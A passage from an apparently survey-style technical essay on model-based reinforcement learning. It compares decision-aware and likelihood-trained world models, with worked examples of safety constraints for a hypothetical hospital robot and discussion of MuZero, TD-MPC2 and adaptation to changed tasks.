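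Training that starts from $\theta=2$ ends at the correct model, $\theta=1$, where the planner pushes with 0.8. But the planner chooses the same push at $\theta=0.25$. That model predicts that the trolley will move only 0.2 m and that pushing harder isn't worth the effort. Training that starts from $\theta=0.1$ ends at this incorrect model, and the real return provides no signal to change it.

### Trying models on the real system

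In *Goal-Driven Dynamics Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, Bansal, Calandra and colleagues (2017) trained a model without gradients. Their method chooses a linear model, designs a controller for it, runs the controller on the real system and records the total cost. It then uses a Gaussian process to estimate the cost of untried models and the uncertainty of each estimate, and chooses the next model from these estimates.

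In the simplest test, the true coefficients of the state and the action were both 1. The search found 1.69 and 2.45, but control was as good as with the true values because both models lead to a controller that removes about 62% of the deviation at each step.

On a simulated car steering to a target, the method came within 1.8% of the best possible cost after 600 trials. Refitting a linear model to all the data by least squares left an average error of 71%, and results varied hugely between runs. On a real miniature quadrotor, the method beat a controller designed from the full physical equations by 12% after 45 trials.

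The approach doesn't scale to neural world models, because Bayesian optimisation works with only about 30 to 40 parameters. Bansal and colleagues also warn that the search may try a model whose controller makes the real system unstable.

### Optimal Model Design

Optimal Model Design, by Nikishin and colleagues, applies the implicit function theorem to neural networks. Its inner problem is to find action values that satisfy the one-step recursion inside the model. Its outer problem was originally to maximise real return, but this needed too many samples, so the practical version instead minimises the error those action values make in the recursion on recorded real transitions.

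With many parameters, dividing by $\partial g/\partial a$ becomes multiplying by the inverse of a very large matrix. Nikishin and colleagues replaced that inverse with the identity matrix and took just one training step on the inner problem for each update of the model. In the trolley example, using the identity matrix would change only the size of the gradient, but with many parameters it can also change the direction. They still saw no benefit from using the true inverse, and suggest that it may help only near an exact inner solution, which the practical method never reaches.

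They tested the method on a version of cartpole with a maximum return of 500. Even with a single unit in each hidden layer, the model learned something useful, and one such run reached 500 although the model's predictions were worse than those of a randomly initialised network. It predicted an almost constant cart velocity and unrealistic cart positions. A likelihood-trained model of the same size used its capacity to follow the fluctuations in velocity, and its returns were much lower. The new method also coped better with distracting state dimensions, and results on half-cheetah were similar.

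The method tended to overestimate action values, so it needed a standard correction that uses two value networks. Nikishin and colleagues suspect that training a model to maximise return makes this bias worse.

### Differentiating through a sampling planner

The cross-entropy method is harder to differentiate because it keeps the best few action sequences and discards the rest. A small change in the model either leaves the selection unchanged or swaps one sequence for another, so the derivative of the selection is zero or undefined. *The Differentiable Cross-Entropy Method* (Amos and Yarats, 2019) instead gives every sequence a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to the number of sequences the ordinary method would keep. A temperature setting controls how sharply the weights separate good sequences from bad ones, and setting it to zero recovers the ordinary method.

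Because this planner is unrolled, training through it can require too much memory. One earlier system draws 1,000 sequences of 12 steps in each of ten rounds, which takes 120,000 model evaluations to choose a single action. Storing all of these evaluations for differentiation was not feasible, so Amos and Yarats trained a decoder that turns a short code into a whole action sequence, and searched over codes with the planner.

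On two simulated running and walking tasks, this planner did almost as well as the full planner while using a tenth as many trajectories. Fine-tuning on real reward narrowed the gap, but it took far more interaction than the researchers had hoped. The fine-tuning changed the decoder and the reward predictor, so it is not evidence that training this way improves the transition model.

### Planners with explicit limits

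None of these methods gave its planner a hard limit, and a limit can make a harmless model error dangerous. If a person stands half a metre beyond the trolley, the model with $\theta=0.25$ predicts that a push of 0.8 will stop the trolley 30 cm short of them. The planner therefore allows the push, and the trolley hits the person. The model found by Bansal and colleagues' search has the same flaw. It predicts that a deviation of 1 will shrink to 0.18 after one step, but the deviation actually shrinks to 0.38, so the real system would break a limit of 0.3 that the model predicts it will meet.

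Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, train planners that do have explicit limits. They treat a model predictive controller as the policy and let reinforcement learning adjust its model, its reward and its limits. If the planner maximises $\hat J_R$ subject to $h_\theta\le 0$, the slope of its predicted value $\hat V$ is

$$\frac{d\hat V}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial\hat J_R}{\partial\theta}-\mu\,\frac{\partial h_\theta}{\partial\theta},$$

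evaluated at the planned actions. Here $\mu$ is the price that the planner itself puts on the limit. The solver computes it along with the plan, so this gradient costs almost nothing extra. The slope of the planned action, which some algorithms need, requires the implicit function theorem again, applied to the conditions that a constrained optimum satisfies.

If the plan does not reach the limit, $\mu$ is zero and the limit contributes nothing to the gradient. Suppose the braking car has a target speed of 10 m/s and must always be able to stop within 10 m. With the constant model's prediction of 7.88 m/s², the predicted stopping distance is 6.3 m, so the limit has no effect on the planned speed. On ice the car needs 25 m and crashes. The planned speed stays at 10 m/s for any prediction above 5 m/s², so its slope with respect to the prediction is zero, and the outer problem has no gradient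 for correcting the prediction after the crash. At a prediction of 4 m/s², the limit binds, the car slows to 8.9 m/s, and the slope is 1.1.

In Gros and Zanon's first test, the target lay exactly on a limit, so this difficulty did not arise. Early on, random disturbances often pushed the system over the limit. Learning then made these violations rarer by adjusting the reward and shifting the model's predictions. The model's coefficients did not converge to those of the real system. When learning could change only the other parameters, it mostly tightened the limits, and performance improved less.

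### When does a wrong model give the right decisions?

Gros and Zanon also proved that a planner with a wrong model can choose optimal actions if its reward makes up for the error. Let $V^*$ be the reward value of a state under the optimal policy, and $Q^*$ the value of an action followed by that policy. The corrected reward is

$$\hat r(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{\hat p}\big[V^*(s')\big].$$

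Adding the model's predicted future value to the corrected reward gives $Q^*$, so the planner ranks actions correctly. In the earlier example with a multiplier of 20, the route past the wall had a true penalised value of 8, but a model that always predicted open floor gave 10. A corrected reward of −2 restores the 8, and the robot takes the detour, which is worth 9. The reward now accounts for the hazard instead of the model, but the imagined cost is still zero, so a multiplier set from it would fall and undo the correction.

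The theorem also requires that $V^*$ stay finite on average along the model's predictions under the optimal policy. If a violation has an infinite penalty, the model must not predict that the optimal policy leads to one.

Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal*, keep the reward fixed and ask what the model must satisfy. It is sufficient that

$$\mathbb E_{p}\big[V^*(s')\big]-\mathbb E_{\hat p}\big[V^*(s')\big]=\Delta\qquad\text{for every }s\text{ and }a,$$

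with the same constant $\Delta$ everywhere. When $\Delta$ is zero, this is value equivalence for the single function $V^*$. Otherwise every value in the model is too low by $\gamma\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, which leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

Anand and colleagues' necessary and sufficient condition is weaker. It uses an action's advantage, which is its value minus that of the best action in the same state. The advantage computed in the model must lie between two increasing functions of the true advantage, both of which are zero at zero. So the best actions must be the same in the model as in reality, but the model can be wrong about how much worse the others are. This condition is close to restating the goal, and checking it requires the optimal values and the real transition probabilities, which would be enough to compute the best policy directly. The researchers therefore recommend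 fitting the model to data first and then fine-tuning it by reinforcement learning.

One example is a battery that buys and sells electricity. A model that predicts the average charge perfectly still leads to a policy far from optimal, because profitable trading runs the battery down to its lower limit, and a planner that uses only the average can't account for the reserve needed against random fluctuations. Average predictions work better when the task is to hold a system near a target, with smooth dynamics and little variation. In a second battery example, a model that met the sufficient condition was nonlinear, although the real battery's average behaviour is linear.

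In a simulation of a heated house in Norway, fine-tuning improved the planner's performance by about 9%. The planner's reward combines electricity cost with comfort, so the 9% figure does not measure how often the temperature left the permitted range of 18 to 23 °C.

In theory, these conditions also keep the system within hard limits. If a violation has a value of minus infinity, so does any action that might cause one, and a model that matches $V^*$ must predict a violation for that action too. But learning algorithms can't work with infinite values, as Gros and Zanon point out, so in practice a violation gets a large finite penalty. Anand and colleagues say they did not specifically address constraint satisfaction or safety.

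Ranking actions correctly is again not enough to meet a limit on expected cost, and small errors add up over a trip. A model that understates the next state's cost value by 0.001 everywhere still ranks actions by cost correctly. But with a discount factor of 0.99, its imagined cost is too low by about 0.1, twice the limit of 0.05 in the wall example.

### Must the accident happen first?

The outer problem provides information about a hazard only when the hazard affects the real score. Suppose the hospital robot hits someone on one trip in 1,000, and the engineer updates the model after every 100 trips. About 90% of these batches contain no collision, so their updates reflect only reward, which usually favours driving faster. The gradient is right on average, but most of its information about safety comes from the few batches with a collision.

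Relaxing the limits, as Gros and Zanon do, is reasonable where a violation during learning does little harm, but not where it could injure a patient. They tuned a controller for a simulated evaporator whose product had to contain at least 25% of the dissolved substance, so a violation meant only a weak batch. The tuned controller kept the concentration higher to reduce violations, and the total cost, including penalties, fell by about 7%.

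Another reply is to separate learning from acting. In one version of Gros and Zanon's method, the old controller keeps running while a copy learns from its data, and engineers can check the copy before they install it. Optimal Model Design also learns from stored transitions. But training on recorded data doesn't prevent a planner from exploiting the model's errors in states the data don't cover. When Amos and Yarats trained their decoder only on recorded data, the controller soon left the states in those data and failed. It seemed to have found states where the model overestimated the reward.

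For exploration, Bansal and colleagues suggest combining their search with methods such as SafeOpt that take safety into account when choosing what to try.

Zanon and Gros (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, restrict what learning may change. Their planner predicts a set $\hat{\mathcal S}_\theta(s,a)$ of possible next states, and its plan must respect the limits for every state in the set. Reinforcement learning can reshape the set to earn more reward, but only if

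$$s_{k+1}\in\hat{\mathcal S}_\theta(s_k,a_k)\qquad\text{for every recorded transition }k.$$

The robot can therefore learn about a hazard without an accident. After the braking car has stopped once on ice on an empty road, its set must always include a deceleration of 2 m/s², no matter how much time a narrower set would save.

The constraint covers only recorded hazards. Zanon and Gros point out that, without further assumptions about the system, no finite record can guarantee that a bounded set contains every future transition. They therefore define safety relative to the probability, given the data, that the set is large enough, and they acknowledge that this probability is hard to compute.

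Their method uses a linear model and counts any nonlinearity as a disturbance, which widens the disturbance set and makes the controller more cautious. Robust planners for nonlinear models exist, but Zanon and Gros note that these typically require a prohibitive amount of computation.

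## Do decision-aware losses beat likelihood in practice?

Wei and colleagues screened 85 search results and kept 46 papers that propose a remedy for objective mismatch. They sorted the papers into four families: distribution correction, value equivalence, differentiable planning (training through the planner), and control as inference (deriving the model and policy objectives from one probabilistic problem). Value equivalence was the most common, so most direct comparisons with likelihood concern value-aware losses.

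### When theory did not meet practice

In an early comparison, maximum likelihood often performed better than a decision-aware loss and needed less computation. Lovatto, Bueno and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Aware Model Learning for Actor-Critic Methods*, combined Farahmand's iterative value-aware loss with actor-critic learning, in which one network chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their value. Their tasks included pushing an object with a simulated robot arm and balancing an inverted pendulum. They concluded that, despite its guarantees, a value-aware model does not ensure better performance in continuous tasks.

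Modhe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, independently got the same result. When they replaced likelihood with a value-aware loss in an existing algorithm, it worked well only on three easy tasks. They attributed this to stale value estimates. The loss relies on a critic meant to estimate the policy's value in the current model. Every model update changes that value, but the algorithm makes many updates before it refits the critic. To address this, they refit the critic on fresh simulated rollouts after every 5 or 20 model updates, without collecting new real data.

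The remedy helped, but how much depended on the baseline. In the SLBO algorithm, value-aware losses with the refitted critic led to higher reward than plain likelihood on most tasks. SLBO's own loss is a stronger baseline than plain likelihood because it also penalises errors in the change from one state to the next. The best value-aware version did better than that loss or about as well on two tasks, Swimmer and Hopper. In MBPO, value-aware losses came close to likelihood on five tasks but did not beat it, and they led to very low reward on Ant and HalfCheetah.

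Stale value estimates may not explain the original failure. Lovatto and colleagues updated the policy and critic a few times for each model update, so their critic had more chance to keep up than the critics in the algorithms that Modhe and colleagues repaired.

### Giving the model an internal state

Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023) proposed a different explanation in *λ-models*. MuZero's model predicts a learned internal state, or latent state, whereas the failed attempts had applied the value-aware loss to models that predict the observed state directly. The team therefore compared both losses using the same kind of latent model on simulated walking and running tasks, with eight random seeds each.

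All the agents in the main comparison had a self-prediction loss, which trains the model to predict the encoding of the next observation, and a loss on predicted reward. The baseline had only these two. The experiment therefore tests whether adding a value-aware loss to prediction helps, but not whether it can replace prediction.

With a latent state, Farahmand's loss became stable and did about as well as MuZero's. Without the latent state and self-prediction, it diverged so badly that none of the eight runs got past 100,000 steps. But the latent state improved the baseline too, and the value-aware losses clearly beat it only on Humanoid-run, the hardest of the three tasks. The differences were small on the other two.

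Voelcker and colleagues then removed a layer from the model and cut its hidden layers from 512 units to 128. With this smaller model, MuZero's loss consistently beat the baseline on the two easier tasks. Farahmand's loss also beat the baseline, but its returns were unstable. On Humanoid-run, none of the small models did better than a random agent.

The value-aware losses did no harm in these deterministic tasks, but that doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that they are "always preferable". A loss that does no harm may still not help, and it takes extra time to compute. A run of 500,000 steps took about 5 hours 20 minutes with the baseline, 5 hours 40 minutes with MuZero's loss and 7 hours 45 minutes with Farahmand's. Modhe and colleagues' results on Ant and HalfCheetah also show that a value-aware loss can do considerable harm in a model without a latent state.

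### How much capacity is enough?

A smaller experiment in *λ-models* varies model capacity in finer steps and does replace likelihood entirely. Voelcker and colleagues generated 16 random problems with 50 states and a fixed policy, and limited the rank of the model's transition matrix. The model can represent any transition probabilities at rank 50 but very few at rank 1. They supplied 100,000 samples, so the amount of data did not limit accuracy. The table gives the average error in the estimated values. In the random version, the most likely next state has probability 0.75 and the other states share the remaining 0.25.

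| Rank of the model | Random: value-aware | Random: likelihood | Deterministic: value-aware | Deterministic: likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83 | 2.63 | 14.0 | 14.3 |
| 3 | 1.87 | 2.41 | 6.2 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.046 | 0.300 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 50 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

The value-aware loss helps most at intermediate model ranks, where likelihood's error can be several times larger. At rank 1 the model is too crude for either loss to produce useful values, and at rank 50 both lead to the right answer. The advantage disappears by rank 7 in the deterministic problems, because they need less capacity, but remains at rank 10 in the random ones.

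So whether a network counts as small depends on the task. This fits the Humanoid-run result, where Voelcker and colleagues think even the full-sized network struggled to model the whole state. It also fits their earlier work on VaGraM, where the value-gradient weights mattered when the network was small or the state had many irrelevant dimensions, but made little difference on the standard version of the same task.

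Model capacity does not explain every result. On an empty grid, Modhe and colleagues found that likelihood needed more experience as the grid grew from 5 by 5 to 16 by 16 squares, and that every value-based loss overtook it on the largest. The problem here seems to be slow learning. The grid also favours value-aware losses somewhat, because squares on opposite sides of the diagonal have the same value and a value-aware model can confuse them without penalty. *Generalisation Ability of Proper Value Equivalence Models in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a TU Delft thesis, suggests that the number of policies covered by the training set also matters. In small tabular problems, likelihood-trained models generalised better when the set covered few policies, and value-equivalent models did better when it covered many.

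It is also unclear how often a real system has capacity to spare. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) trained single agents on 80 simulated tasks at once. The average score, out of 100, rose from 16.0 with 1 million parameters to 57.1 with 19 million and 70.6 with 317 million, and had not clearly levelled off. These figures are for the whole agent, including its value and policy networks, so the transition model may not have been what limited the smaller agents. But the results give no reason to assume that a general-purpose robot will have a model large enough to make the choice of loss irrelevant.

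### Why strong agents mix their losses

The most successful agents of this kind train on both value and prediction. MuZero's original loss had no term for predicting observations or their encodings, which was a serious weakness when data was limited. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which adds a self-prediction loss to MuZero and makes two other changes. It was tested on 26 Atari games with about two hours of play per game, on a scale where 0 is the score of random play and 1 is the score of a human player.

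| Agent | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 0.562 | 0.227 |
| EfficientZero without self-prediction | 0.881 | 0.340 |
| EfficientZero without reward sums | 1.482 | 0.552 |
| EfficientZero without corrected value targets | 1.47 | 0.84 |
| EfficientZero | 1.943 | 1.090 |

Removing self-prediction reduced scores the most. The mean is sensitive to a few games (Breakout alone contributes more than a quarter of EfficientZero's mean), but the median also fell by more than two thirds.

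Ye and colleagues explain this by the amount of information in each training signal. The reward and the value target are each a single number. In many games the reward is nearly always zero, and the value target is noisy because it depends on the agent's own estimates. The encoding of the next screen has at least a few hundred dimensions, so it provides much more information per transition. They also trained a decoder to turn internal states back into images. It could roughly reconstruct future screens from the full model's predictions, but not from those of the model without self-prediction.

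The benefit may be smaller when observations are simple. Ye and colleagues cite an earlier study that added a similar loss to MuZero in two low-dimensional tasks, with mixed results. Even in Atari, they describe the effect of their loss as faster training when data is plentiful.

One of the other two changes has EfficientZero predict the sum of rewards along a path instead of each reward, because MuZero's search only needs the sum. In Pong, it is hard to predict the exact frame in which a player will lose a point, but easy to predict that a player who stays still will lose it soon. Removing this change halved the median score. EfficientZero therefore gained from predicting less about the timing of rewards, as well as from predicting more about the next state.

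TD-MPC2 combines the same ingredients for robots. At each step of a short recorded sequence, its loss adds three terms:

$$\underbrace{\|\hat z_{t+1}-h(s_{t+1})\|^2}_{\text{self-prediction}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(\hat r_t,r_t)}_{\text{reward}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{CE}(\hat q_t,q_t)}_{\text{value}},$$

where $h$ is the encoder, $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the predicted encoding, $q_t$ is the value target, and CE is cross-entropy, a loss for classification. (The program sorts rewards and values into bins, so that tasks with large rewards don't dominate.) Training treats $h(s_{t+1})$ as a fixed target in the first term. Otherwise the encoder could help to reduce the error by making all its encodings alike.

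Hansen and colleagues found that TD-MPC2 outperformed DreamerV3, which learns to reconstruct its observations, across 104 continuous control tasks. On ten tasks with camera images, the two agents did about equally well. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of TD-MPC2's mixed loss, because the agents differ in much else. TD-MPC2 plans at every step, while DreamerV3 trains a policy on imagined rollouts, and DreamerV3 had numerical failures on some of the hardest tasks. The main ablations of TD-MPC2 vary features such as the normalisation and the number of value networks, but not the terms of the model's loss.

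Dreamer also shows that a mainly predictive loss can be enough to train a strong agent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the Dreamer family has kept its reconstruction term throughout, and Hansen and colleagues acknowledge the family's strong results in Atari and Minecraft.

Researchers still build on this mixture. *Generalizable Robotic Insertion with World Models* (2026), which trains a robot to fit parts together on 90 assemblies and tests it on 10 others, uses the same three terms as TD-MPC2. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control but lists reliability in deployment as an open problem. The mixture's popularity is weaker evidence than an ablation because engineers often adopt a working design as a whole.

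Self-prediction may also explain why value-aware losses add so little in some of these comparisons. A loss on raw observations makes the model use capacity on every pixel. With self-prediction, the encoder can drop details irrelevant to the task or hard to predict, which removes part of the problem that value-aware losses were meant to solve.

### What the mixture does to a rare cost

The encoder can also discard information about a hazard. If it encodes open floor and the spot beside the wall identically, neither self-prediction nor reward value can detect a model that confuses them. Adding loss terms for cost and cost value pushes the encoder to represent the two places differently.

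Even then, the terms can conflict. In an appendix to *λ-models*, Voelcker and colleagues point out that squared error pulls a deterministic model towards the average encoding of the possible next states, and that the value of this average generally differs from the average of those states' values. They discuss reward value, but the same problem can make a model underestimate safety costs.

Suppose the hospital robot's internal state is its distance from the wall. An action leaves it 1 m away with probability 0.9 and touching the wall with probability 0.1, so self-prediction trains the model towards the average, 0.9 m. Let the cost value be 1 at the wall and fall steadily to 0 at 0.2 m. The true expected cost value is then 0.1, but the cost value at the predicted distance is 0.

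| Predicted distance | Cost value there | Added self-prediction loss | Added cost-value loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 m | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.18 m | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.52 |

The columns leave out the part of each loss that no prediction can remove. With equal weights, the model predicts 0.90 m and misses the whole cost, even though its loss includes a term for cost value. That term would need more than 50 times the weight to make 0.18 m the better prediction. Even then, gradient descent starting from 0.90 m might never reach 0.18 m, because the cost value is flat beyond 0.20 m. The conflict disappears if the encoder learns an internal state of which cost value is a linear function, since averaging is then harmless. A stochastic model could also avoid the conflict by predicting the two outcomes separately.

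### Return is not a measure of violations

The experiments above would not reveal this kind of failure because none of them reports a constraint cost. Modhe and colleagues measured return or success, as did Hansen and colleagues. Ye and colleagues measured game scores, and *λ-models* measured return and value error. On these measures, a loss that raised return by letting the agent take more risks would look like an improvement.

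Huang et al. and Latyshev et al. both measured cost when they tested reconstruction, but neither group replaced likelihood with a value-aware loss while keeping the rest of the agent fixed.

Wei and colleagues hope that decision-aware training could simplify or even remove the pessimistic penalties that keep a policy from exploiting errors in its model when it learns from a fixed dataset. That is reasonable to try when the only goal is reward, but these results don't yet justify dropping the penalties for a robot with a cost limit. Hansen and colleagues warn that giving a learned model unconstrained control of a physical robot can lead to catastrophic failure if there are no additional safety checks.

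## What happens when the policy, the task or the limit changes?

Nearly all of these comparisons tested an agent on the task it was trained for. In use, a hospital may give its robot a new task or lower the limit on collisions. A decision-aware model can then fail where a likelihood-trained one would not, because its training did not penalize errors that had no effect on the value functions it was trained with.

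Grimm and colleagues proved a formal version of this in 2021. Suppose the state has two parts, $x$ and $y$, and the value of every policy in the chosen set depends only on $x$. A proper value-equivalent model can then assign any dynamics to $y$. Their example of $y$ is the background of an image, which is irrelevant. But $y$ is irrelevant only for a given reward and set of policies, and it may matter if either changes.

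### Three kinds of change

Changing only the policy can make a model's value estimates wrong. The model that always predicted open floor gave the correct reward and cost values when the hospital robot moved slowly, but it left out the cost of scraping the wall when the robot moved at full speed.

A new reward can depend on things that didn't affect the old one. If the hospital also wants the robot to collect used meal trays, the old model may predict that trays vanish when they leave the camera's view, because trays had no effect on the old values. Even with a correct reward function for the new task, the planner would then be scoring predicted states that contain no trays.

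In a constrained task, changing the limit is different from changing the cost function. Suppose the main corridor has a reward value of 10 and a cost of 0.05 per trip, and a service passage has a reward value of 9 and a cost of 0.03. The robot has always used the corridor, and its model is accurate there but predicts a cost of only 0.01 in the passage. If the limit drops from 0.05 to 0.02, the robot switches to the passage and exceeds the new limit. The cost function is unchanged, so tightening the limit is a case of changing the policy. It usually raises the multiplier too, which is why the model that matched the penalised value at a single multiplier failed.

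A new kind of hazard can be harder to handle. Suppose the hospital bans the robot from rooms with an isolation sign on the door. If the model's encoder still records the sign, engineers can train a new cost predictor on the existing internal state, though they may also have to retrain the transition function. If the encoder has dropped the sign, no cost predictor that reads only the internal state can recover it, however many labelled examples it is trained on.

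### How well does MuZero's model judge other policies?

MuZero's loss trains its model along the actions that the agent really took, and the theory covers only the policy that collected the data. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured how far the model's accuracy extends beyond that policy. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and saved each agent's networks at several points in training. All three tasks are deterministic. For a state and a sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the real discounted reward with the model's prediction:

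$$\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\hat r_{t+k}\Big|.$$

For a policy, they averaged the difference over the action sequences that the policy would produce.

On the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero for very short horizons and grew with the horizon. The longest horizons were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout, the same lengths for which the model was unrolled in training. So the model was not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had generated its data.

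Next, He and colleagues ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two tasks, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the model's error. This held in all three tasks and at every stage of training they examined.

Unlikely action sequences are mostly bad ones, so the team also tested policies that an agent might sensibly adopt. They used the model from one point in training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors on later, better policies. If a model undervalues a better policy, searching the model more deeply will not find it. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for two policies to earn different rewards, and it was stronger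 over 50 steps.

### How the policy prior hides the weakness

These errors are hard to reconcile with MuZero's success until one looks at how it searches. At each point in the search tree, MuZero tries the action with the highest score

$$\hat Q(s,a)+c\;\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $\hat Q$ is the estimated value, $N(s,a)$ counts how often the search has already tried the action, and $c$ is close to 1.25. The factor $\pi_\theta$ is the policy prior, a network's guess at which action the search will end up choosing.

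Suppose two actions look equally good, but the prior gives one of them 99% and the other 1%. The search will first try the unlikely action after about a hundred visits to the likely one. With 50 simulations per decision, it would never try the unlikely action without the noise that MuZero adds for exploration. With equal priors, it would try both actions within the first few simulations.

He and colleagues removed this guidance by giving every action the same prior. They also replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model, so that good value estimates could not make up for a bad model. This free search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search with the real simulator. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the prior, planning with the learned model did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander,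 but the improvement was far smaller than with the real simulator. In Breakout, planning with the learned model could not beat the prior.

Random rollouts consist mostly of actions the agent would not take, so this is a harsher test than normal play. They can't be the whole explanation, because planning with the real simulator used the same rollouts and did better. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues measured the error along the simulated trajectories themselves and found that it was smaller when the prior guided the search. The prior therefore seems both to save time and to keep the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. He and colleagues speculate that the model helps MuZero mostly by giving it a richer representation of values and policies, rather than by letting it discover new plans. They limit their conclusions to MuZero's original loss and leave open how models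 with additional prediction losses would perform.

The prior can protect the robot only while familiar actions remain good. If a corridor becomes dangerous or the limit tightens, the robot has to do something unfamiliar. A search that follows the old prior will keep returning to the old route, but dropping the prior will make the search rely on the model where its errors are largest.

### Changing the reward after training

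van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, designed a test for this situation. An agent learns a task with two goals at opposite ends, worth 4 and 2, so from most places it should head for the first. Then the first goal's reward drops to 1. For a while the agent sees only a small area around that goal, which it cannot leave. An agent that plans well with a good model should conclude that it must now head for the other goal from almost everywhere, without revisiting the rest of the environment. The regret counts the further training steps it needs, weighted by how often it still fails.

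An experiment in a small grid compared a model that predicts one step ahead with models that predict where the agent will be two or five steps after an action. The longer predictions depend on what the agent does in between, so those models assume the agent still follows the old policy.

| Model predicts | Regret without earlier training (thousands of steps) | Regret after the change |
|---|---|---|
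| 1 step ahead | 43.0 | 1.7 |
| 2 steps ahead | 40.3 | 24.9 |
| 5 steps ahead | 34.5 | 34.8 |

The five-step model learned a single task fastest, but its earlier training did not help after the change. The one-step model learned more slowly but could reuse almost everything it had learned. On a harder task, in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, MuZero's lowest regret was 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for a model-free method and 0 for ideal planning. MuZero could therefore reuse some, but not all, of what it had learned.

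Training a model to predict observations does not guarantee that an agent will adapt either. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test on a simulated two-jointed arm with two targets. PlaNet and DreamerV2, which both learn to reconstruct camera images, failed to adapt. While old records remained in memory, DreamerV2's reward predictor kept overestimating the reward at the first target. When the researchers cleared the memory before the change, the predictor learned the new reward but forgot what it had learned about the rest of the space. The paper's maps show errors in predicted reward, so we can't tell from them whether the transition predictions were still accurate.

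*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes discarding the oldest records of states close to newly visited ones and keeping the records from everywhere else. DreamerV2 adapted with this change. Stale records could make a cost predictor dangerous. Suppose the robot's memory holds 1,000 visits to a spot that used to be harmless and 10 recent visits with a cost of 1 each. Least squares predicts a cost of about 0.01 there, which would satisfy a limit of 0.05. If the engineers know the new cost function, they can relabel the old records, provided those records contain the information needed to compute the new costs.

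In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) changed a hazard itself. When harmless lava in a grid world became harmful, DreamerV2 adapted fully and faster than PPO, which doesn't use a world model. When harmful lava became safe and opened up a shortcut, DreamerV2 never found it. The results probably differed because an agent that walks on lava soon discovers that it hurts, whereas an agent that avoids lava gets no evidence that it has become safe. Even when adaptation succeeded, the agents could learn of the change only by experiencing it, which for the hospital robot would mean an accident.

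Balloch compares the underlying problem to that of a commuter who has only driven one route to work. The commuter's mental map covers little beyond that route, so it doesn't help when the road closes. A world model trained on the states its own policy visits can be similarly unhelpful outside those states, even if its loss is purely predictive.

### New levels and new tasks

Adding a prediction loss to MuZero helps with some kinds of novelty. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, trained agents on 500 levels of each of 16 video games and tested them on unseen levels, which had new layouts and backgrounds but the same rules and rewards. MuZero scored 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding image reconstruction raised this to 0.57, and adding self-prediction raised it to 0.64. With only ten training levels, the extra losses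 barely helped.

They also trained decoders to see what each model's internal state contained. In a chase game, plain MuZero's state contained precise information about the character's current position but lost it five steps ahead. The model with a reconstruction loss could still predict the position. The character's position is surely relevant to the reward in such a game, so training on reward and value alone did not teach the model even the dynamics that its task required.

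The results were different for new rewards. The same team trained agents on 10 or 45 tasks with a simulated robot arm, then tested them on new tasks. The table shows the share of successful episodes.

| | Q-learning (no model) | MuZero | MuZero with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| New tasks, no further training | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| New tasks, after fine-tuning | 80.1% | 94.1% | 97.5% |
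| 45 training tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| New tasks, no further training | 10.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| New tasks, after fine-tuning | 78.1% | 76.7% | 81.7% |

Reconstruction made almost no difference before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it raised final success rates somewhat but did not help the agents learn the new tasks any faster. Anand, Walker and colleagues suggest that value-equivalent models may be poorly suited to new tasks because their training emphasises features that mattered for the old ones. They also offer explanations unrelated to the loss. The data came from agents pursuing the old tasks, and an agent has to discover what a new task rewards before a good model can help it. The low scores are therefore not clear evidence of a fault in the model.

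More recent systems have made better use of prediction across tasks. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) describes DreamZero, a robot model that predicts video along with its actions. On tasks absent from its training, DreamZero completed 39.5% of the required progress on average. Policies trained from scratch to map images and instructions to actions completed less than 1%. On another robot arm, DreamZero fully succeeded in 22.5% of trials, compared with 12.5% and 7.5% for two pretrained competitors. These systems differ in much more than their loss, and none of these figures measures safety.

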